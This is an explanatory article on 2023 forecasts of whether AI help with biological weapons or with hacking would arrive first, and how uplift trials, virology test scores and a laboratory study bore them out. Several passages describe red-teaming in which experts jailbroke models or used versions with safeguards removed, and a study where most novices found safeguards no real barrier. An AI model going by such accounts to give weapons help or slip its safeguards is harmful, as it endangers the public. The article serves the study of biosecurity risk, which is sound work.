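# Early predictions of which dangerous AI capability would arrive first, and how they fared

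## What counts as a dangerous AI capability arriving first

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. A model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers, company heads and governments have argued about which of these abilities would arrive first, partly because defences take time to build and nobody can build them all at once. In many of the prominent warnings of 2022 and 2023, the first was expected to be help with biological weapons or mass persuasion. By late 2026, the fastest advances had come in coding, carrying out long tasks autonomously, and hacking. Hacking was the first ability that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rated Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. However, help with biological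 weapons had reached High, the level below, before hacking did.

Some of the early warnings may have been wrong, as that sequence suggests. But people who agree on every event since 2023 can still disagree about which hazard came first, depending on whether they count test results or victims. And someone who named biology first in 2023 may have meant only that it was the worst hazard on the list.

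### Capability, uplift, agent, threshold

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gave an early account of what makes a capability dangerous. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper focused on extreme harm, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to the political order, such as a war between states. It distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, so a model that could write a working attack on a bank's servers but reliably refuses still has the capability. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues the wrong ends.

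For biological weapons, the usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) described an experiment that would measure this directly. Capable people with no relevant training would try to produce a weapon, using time, money, basic equipment, a search engine and the model. A control group would have everything except the model. Because nobody can run that experiment safely, he proposed harmless stand-ins, such as producing a pathogen that does not spread between people but poses similar problems in the laboratory. If, for example, 12 in 100 novices succeeded with the model and 10 in 100 without it, the uplift would be two percentage points, which would mean that most of the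 model's apparently dangerous knowledge was already available elsewhere.

Measuring how much a model helps a novice works less well for hacking. An agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, can attempt a break-in by itself. Testers can therefore measure both whether the model completed the break-in and how much it helped a person.

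A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Karnofsky calls these thresholds tripwires and describes their logic as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a fairly detailed scheme of this kind, but they explained little about how they had chosen their thresholds. The wording also left a lot to judgement. One of Google's thresholds described a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and Google would have to decide how much help counted as significant.

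### Four senses of "first"

An ability can arrive in tests, by a developer's declaration, through documented misuse, or as large-scale harm. Each of these has its own date.

In tests, an ability arrives when testers see a model do the dangerous thing or a safe stand-in for it. The date depends heavily on the test. Answering questions about biological weapons is far easier than coaching an amateur through making one, and Karnofsky noted that the tests in companies' published policies were the easier kind. Tests can also date an ability too late, because a model may have it before anyone knows to look for it. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better.

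A declaration is a developer's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, and it reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability. Karnofsky argued that once a model passes the hardest test anyone can practically run, developers should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real and act accordingly. He granted that passing a controlled test is not the same as raising real-world risk. A company that follows his advice will sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold before the danger is proven.

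Misuse is documented only if someone attempts it and someone notices and publishes a report. Frequent crimes that leave traces on computers will therefore probably be documented sooner than rare, secret ones.

Shevlane and colleagues observed that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on extreme harm often fail, so years could pass between the first misuse of a capability and the first catastrophe. The date of the first catastrophe also depends on the threshold for harm. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, cost an estimated $10 billion. A similar attack carried out by AI would be right at Karnofsky's lower figure and far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

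Whether biological weapons or hacking comes first depends on what counts as arrival. In tests, the order depends on difficulty: an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, but a model could have passed an easy biology quiz well before that. Some developers declared a biological threshold crossed before a hacking one, and brought in stronger safeguards, such as Anthropic's ASL-3, as a result. Hacking is ahead in documented misuse. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Biology could still be the first to cause large-scale harm, because a single engineered epidemic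 could cost trillions of dollars, as the COVID-19 pandemic did, while thousands of break-ins could each be too small to count.

### Why a worry is not a forecast

A person who ranks one hazard above the rest may think it the most severe, the most likely or the soonest, and people seldom say which. These rankings can differ. For example, a hypothetical hazard with a 1% chance of happening this year and a cost of $5 trillion has an expected loss of $50 billion, while one with a 90% chance and a cost of $20 billion has an expected loss of $18 billion. Someone could reasonably worry more about the unlikely hazard while expecting the other to arrive sooner.

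Karnofsky treated a capability's potential damage and its chance of emerging relatively soon as separate criteria. He thought a basic chemical or biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage. For hacking, he thought tens of billions a year plausible if AI made powerful exploits far more common and defenders could not keep up, and he judged the overall case for hacking as a risk probably weaker than the case for some others. But he also remarked that finding and exploiting software flaws arguably plays to the strengths of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. His ordering by severity was therefore not a prediction of which capability would arrive first, and he may have suspected that they would arrive in the reverse order.

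A capability can also arrive early and do little lasting damage. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where the first wave of AI-assisted scams might push banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before losses grow very large. A forecaster who ranked fraud low for this reason was not predicting that it would arrive late.

Experts also rank risks differently depending on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated the severity of risks within their own expertise, then picked from all 24 risks the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. The most common pick, at 26.8%, was "weapons & cyberattacks". Because that option combines two risks, the result doesn't show which worried the specialists more, let alone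 which they expected sooner.

### What people feared in 2023

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues published a table of nine dangerous AI capabilities. The first is hacking, in which a model discovers weaknesses in computer systems, writes code to exploit them, and evades detection once it is inside a network. The next four are deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons, such as a bioweapon that a model assembles with human help. The last four are long-range planning, building other AI systems, a model's awareness of its own situation, and its ability to spread copies of itself.

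The table is an unranked list, which the authors called non-exhaustive and put no dates on. They did predict that the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities, with users, hired workers or other AI systems sometimes supplying a missing one. Testing at the time also covered several capabilities. Testers had tried OpenAI's GPT-4 on hacking operations and on buying certain chemical compounds, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

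AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected a much larger set of opinions. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering each a $50 reward. It received 2,778 replies, from 15% of those with working addresses (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In one block of questions, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86%, and the manipulation of large-scale public opinion from 79%. The share was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for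 worsening economic inequality.

Hacking was not among the eleven scenarios. The journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, lists them all, and the other six concern bias, automation, human isolation and AI systems with the wrong goals. A respondent who feared AI-driven hacking could have counted it under "powerful tools" or used the write-in option, which only 115 people did. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers worried about falsehood and manipulation, but not that they thought hacking was a lesser or later danger.

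The shares also don't show when respondents expected each scenario. Someone who expected deepfakes within a year could tick the same box as someone who expected them in 2050. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the scenarios were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He was mainly criticizing the questions on human extinction, but his point also applies to the concern ratings. Grace and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their results cannot separate scenarios people found especially disastrous from those they found especially likely.

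Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Grace and colleagues did ask for dates. About 250 respondents considered each of 39 tasks, and each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability that AI could do the task by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the chance reached 50%. One task was close to hacking. It required AI to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, given a one-sentence instruction and no further human help. Respondents thought AI would more likely than not be able to do this within ten years, but they expected it last of the 33 tasks they put in that period, after folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel.

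That counts as a forecast, and it put an ability close to hacking surprisingly late. But it covers only part of an attacker's work, and none of the 39 tasks involved pathogens or persuasion, so there are no dates for those to compare it with. The dates also depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could outdo people at every task, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

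Expectations in 2023 were mixed, and few came with dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a timeframe of two to three years for biological attacks, while the British government ranked hacking high among the near-term dangers. How well "biology or persuasion first" describes these expectations depends on the individual predictions and on what each forecaster meant by "first".

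## Dario Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks within two to three years

Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, gave his timeframe on 25 July 2023 while testifying before a US Senate subcommittee alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

### What Amodei told the Senate

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when Amodei expected them. Short-term risks were already present or soon would be, and included bias, loss of privacy, factual errors, and misinformation or propaganda. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Long-term risks would come from systems that act with much more autonomy, which could become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity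 as a whole.

Amodei put propaganda ahead of biological attacks on his timetable, but biological attacks were the first harm on it that could kill people on a very large scale.

Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon required expertise that nobody could get from Google or textbooks, and that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces", which could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale attack. Counted from the hearing, two to three years meant between 25 July 2025 and 25 July 2026.

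Amodei predicted an ability, which might or might not lead to an attack. He gave no probability for the "substantial risk", which he said would arise if developers and governments did not put appropriate guardrails in place.

That condition was easily dropped, and Amodei left it out when he summarized his testimony aloud, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Before he spoke, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the room that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, or possibly less. Reuters headlined its report the next day *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

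In his written testimony, Amodei was concerned about misuse "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry as well as biology, within the same two to three years. He wanted tests for national security risks, including hacking, to have top priority because the threats were imminent and severe. But Anthropic had studied only biology in depth, and he wrote that he suspected similar misuse might be possible in the other fields. His spoken opening did not mention AI-assisted hacking. He never said that biology would come before hacking, although a senator listening that day could easily have got that impression.

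### The evidence behind the warning

Amodei's extrapolation depended on how fast AI systems were growing in power, which he measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Together these figures imply growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year. Over the two to three years of his warning, power would therefore grow between 32-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast rate).

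The range is wide, but the bigger gap in the argument is that the formula doesn't convert computing power into help with a weapon. A model 100 times as powerful might fill in one more missing step or all of them.

Amodei took his starting point from a six-month study, which Anthropic described the day after the hearing in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. The experts worked without the monitoring that covered the public version, and they learned to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse.

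The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas Anthropic studied. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing fairly fast, and expected the risk to become real in two to three years rather than five or more.

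Outsiders could not check this reasoning because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, and there were no public scores from which to draw the trend line. Anthropic also listed a comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so the claim that models provided help beyond what was already on the internet rested on the experts' judgement.

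*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) was also prominent in the debate. In it, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described taking drug-design software that normally avoids toxic molecules and having it seek them out. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. The result alarmed many people, but it concerned chemistry rather than biology, and the software was a specialized tool used by experts. The team made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show how much harder the steps after design would be.

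Emily Soice and colleagues tested something closer to Amodei's scenario in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023). In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and general guidance on how someone might acquire them.

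However, no second group of students attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure uplift. OpenAI later made the same objection to a group of studies that included the classroom exercise and Anthropic's work. It said the studies had shown that models could provide dangerous information, but not that models made it easier to get.

### The first controlled tests

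RAND, an American research organisation, published a test with the missing comparison in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and planned a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

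Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, and those made without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis of an effective attack.

But a comparison with just four internet-only plans can detect only a large effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the result is compatible with models that improved a plan by 0.8 points or worsened it by 1.2. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, so the test measured the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

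The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds. Two knew little about biology or language models, and scored lowest and third lowest of all 15 teams even though they had a model. The third was skilled with language models, including at jailbreaking, and scored highest. Mouton and colleagues attributed its score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. This team had also skipped the formal review that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

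OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed a few days later. (LLM stands for large language model.) OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI gave each person five written tasks, and the experts who graded the answers did not know which ones had involved GPT-4.

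On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. By a standard calculation, a comparison with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the average person with the model outscores almost four in five of those without it. The study would often miss a smaller advantage, which might still help someone make a weapon.

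These results do not contradict Amodei. Anthropic had said that the effect in 2023 was probably small, and tests like these tend to miss small effects. The tests also couldn't check his extrapolation, because it was about models nobody had built yet. But the results weakened the case that the danger had already been demonstrated, and the tests gave later researchers a method for measuring it.

### How the warning fared

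Test results moved in the direction Amodei expected. By March 2025, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices with the company's newest model did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than those without a model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Results were stronger for Claude Opus 4, released that May. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Within a year, Claude had also gone from below to above expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems.

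In its 2026 safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a similar trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who used the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. This time the difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

So models were filling in more of the missing pieces, but nobody had publicly shown that they could fill in all of them. Laboratory evidence that models help is weaker still. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people do basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, but eight people are too few to settle this. A much larger trial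 by the research organisation Active Site also found no significant overall benefit for novices.

The warning came true slightly early if judged by developers' own declarations. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 about two months before Amodei's window opened, and OpenAI gave its first High rating for biology the same year. But Anthropic called its decision a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training. This is a much weaker claim than the one in Amodei's testimony, and it is not independent confirmation because it came from the company he runs.

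Judged by documented misuse, the warning has not come true. As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly known biological attack attributed to AI help. The clearest statement on this comes from Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that people had already used language models in attacks, but not biological ones. A failed or secret attempt since then could have gone unreported, but an attack that caused large-scale harm would be much harder to miss.

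This absence is only weak evidence against the warning, because biological attacks were already very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. That is fewer than one a year, and most killed nobody. Even if AI had made a large attack several times as likely, three years without one would be unsurprising.

### Whether safeguards prevented an attack

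Amodei's written warning described what would happen unless people acted, and people did act on his concerns, so the absence of an attack would not be evidence that he was wrong. By the time of the hearing, Anthropic had already trained its model to refuse more harmful requests and added filters. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced AI tools could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. From mid-2025, Anthropic ran a separate program to detect and block answers related to biological weapons, which added almost 5% to the cost of running some models. OpenAI also monitors for biological misuse and, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, can suspend accounts and in extreme cases notify the police.

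This defence could be made for almost any warning of a disaster that did not happen, so it needs evidence that the safeguards stopped someone who would otherwise have succeeded. Little such evidence is public. OpenAI's account describes what the company does about misuse, but a policy of suspending accounts doesn't show that any of their owners was close to making a weapon.

There is also some evidence that safeguards were easy to get past. *LLM novice uplift*, from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, studied non-experts who used language models for biology tasks with possible harmful applications. Nearly 90% of them said that safeguards posed no meaningful barrier to getting relevant information. However, they were answering test questions on a computer. A would-be attacker would need much longer and more specific help, which filters might be better at catching. Amodei had also warned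 in 2023 that bad actors could turn to openly released models, whose safeguards the original developer can't enforce.

Safeguards can explain why no attack took place, but not why plans still fell short in Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, because the company had removed the safeguards for those trials. The conditions were close to those in Amodei's warning, which concerned a 2025 model without guardrails. The model helped a great deal, but the trials did not show that it could supply everything an attacker needed.

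A simpler explanation for the lack of attacks is that very few people want to carry one out. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. A disturbed person might lack the patience for a process that takes months, or might not want to risk infection. If so, neither the safeguards nor the limits of the models did much to prevent attacks, and the danger could grow without any increase in attacks.

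### Amodei's view in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject halfway through the window he had predicted, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world. He wrote that biology was still the area that worried him most, because an attack could kill millions and would be hard to defend against. His argument had shifted somewhat from missing knowledge to the link between ability and motive. People with the skill to make a biological weapon usually have careers and a lot to lose, while people who most want to kill at random usually lack the skill. He feared that a model able to guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months would break this link.

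He estimated from Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How alarming that is depends on the starting point, since tripling could raise the chance of success from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. He thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. So six months after the window opened, he thought the ability he had warned about was near but might not have arrived.

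Amodei was less cautious about the past, writing that sceptics in 2023 had been wrong to say that models offered nothing beyond Google, and that by the end of that year models were clearly more useful than Google for some steps. Anthropic may have had private evidence for this. The RAND and OpenAI tests, which used models from that period, were too small to confirm the claim or rule it out.

Amodei no longer gave a date for an attack. He said he would bet against one happening as soon as it became widely possible, but he thought there was a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, given how many people would have access to the models. This prediction separates an ability from its use more carefully than his 2023 testimony did. It is also harder to check, because no single year without an attack would disprove it.

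Amodei acknowledged that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, some of them at large scale and for state espionage. He still gave biology more space because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. These are reasons to consider biological attacks worse, but they don't imply that such attacks would come before AI-led hacking.

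By June 2026, with his two-to-three-year window almost over, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview showed AI posed very real risks to cybersecurity, and that he believed biological risks "may soon follow".

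## Expert forecasts of AI virology scores and a laboratory trial

Amodei's two-to-three-year window began in July 2025, during the Active Site trial, which tested part of his prediction in a laboratory. For eight weeks, beginners in Massachusetts attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, and half of the participants had help from AI models. Also in July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, published forecasts of when models would match a leading team of virologists on a written test. It later collected forecasts of the trial's results.

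Most forecasters were wrong about both the virology test score and the laboratory trial. Models reached the score more than five years before the typical forecaster expected, but they helped beginners in the laboratory much less than expected.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. The questions, many of which include images, are about practical laboratory problems and are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. The virologists had run into many of these problems in their own experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, counts 279 questions in the full test and notes that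 it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that would be useful to someone making a dangerous virus, but not whether that person could make one.

Each question on the test lists 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model has to pick out every true one and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since ten statements allow 1,024 possible answers. Virologists answered questions from their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and permission to look things up. They averaged 22.2%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study of non-experts. A single misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, so this score doesn't mean virologists are usually wrong about practical matters.

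OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored higher than 53% of the virologists on this test. OpenAI's o3, released less than a year later in April 2025, scored higher than about 95%.

### A score expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory research. The institute asked participants to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI models reached various levels of ability.

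The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. If models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years. That team's score is harder to match than that of a typical virologist working alone.

According to the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought models would not reach this bar until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio measured how well teams of virologists did, they found that o3 had already reached it. The generalists had been as wrong about the timing as the experts. The institute thought models had probably also passed another of its bars, on long written questions about making biological threats.

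The forecasters seem to have misjudged the models that already existed as well as the speed of progress. GPT-4o was probably available when they answered, and anyone who had given it the test would have found that it outscored the average virologist. They had some excuse, because they answered before o3 came out and probably before anyone had published scores on the test, so they had no trend to extend.

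Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the danger had just increased fivefold. AI Frontiers went much further, saying that publicly available models increased the risk "by orders of magnitude". It argued that only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes, and few of them want to start a pandemic, while hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot. This assumes that a model that answers virology questions well can pass on a virologist's skills to someone who has none. The test can't check that assumption because it doesn't involve doing experiments.

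The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in the results should be due to the models rather than to differences between the people.

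Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them biology or gave them instructions for the experiments. They had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The models, which included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

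The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus by putting DNA into human cells. Together these approximate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial was easier in some ways than actually building one, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

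Four people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

### What the forecasters had predicted

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results in advance. Thirty were superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts, and 17 were virologists. The trial's designers had also assumed certain success rates to decide how many people to recruit.

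| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected models to help but overestimated how well the people who had them would do. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, possibly because they underestimated how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small and their answers varied a lot, so the differences between them could partly be due to chance.

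The virologists' main error was overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The trial can't establish which proportional increase was closer to the truth, but the virologists' 30% baseline was so high that their forecasts would have been far off even if they had been exactly right about the models' effect.

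### What nine successes can rule out

The trial had only nine successes, so the uncertainty is large. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which by a standard calculation is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 13%. This range excludes the forecasts of 16%, 27% and 40% for people with models, at least for beginners working under these conditions. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models changed the success rate by between −9.9 and +6.9 percentage points, whereas the median forecasts for the two groups were 15 points apart.

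The trial does not rule out a large proportional effect. Its data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Models could, for example, have doubled the chance from 5% to 10%, which would matter if many people were trying. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

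So the result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not get a large share of beginners through this work in eight weeks, but it is not evidence that the models were useless.

### Smaller signs of help

The group with models did better on several of the trial's other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of this group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 62%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at the task about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

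Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for the other tasks. The group with models did slightly better at producing the virus (18% against 12%), measuring small volumes of liquid (82% against 78%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%). It did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these gaps is large enough to mean much by itself. But Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a higher share of the group with models completed the step.

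The 21 steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who fails at an early step can't reach the later ones. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

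### Larger gains on a computer

Models helped beginners much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program and did longer technical tasks, each either with models or with only the internet.

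Across all the tasks, models raised beginners' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' 22.2%. Beginners with models also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

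The written results come from only ten people, and some participants had already worked on testing language models. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they could not use AI, so the beginners' higher scores with models may mostly mean that the models beat the virologists. On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the beginners using models, so the beginners' own contribution often seems to have lowered the score.

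The models did not help participants with one set of tasks, a virus-design problem for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Participants without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding the right paper is one of the main ways models help beginners, and that providing it removed much of the advantage.

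Both studies used models from about the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the much larger gains on computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two results that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

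### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that models would have helped.

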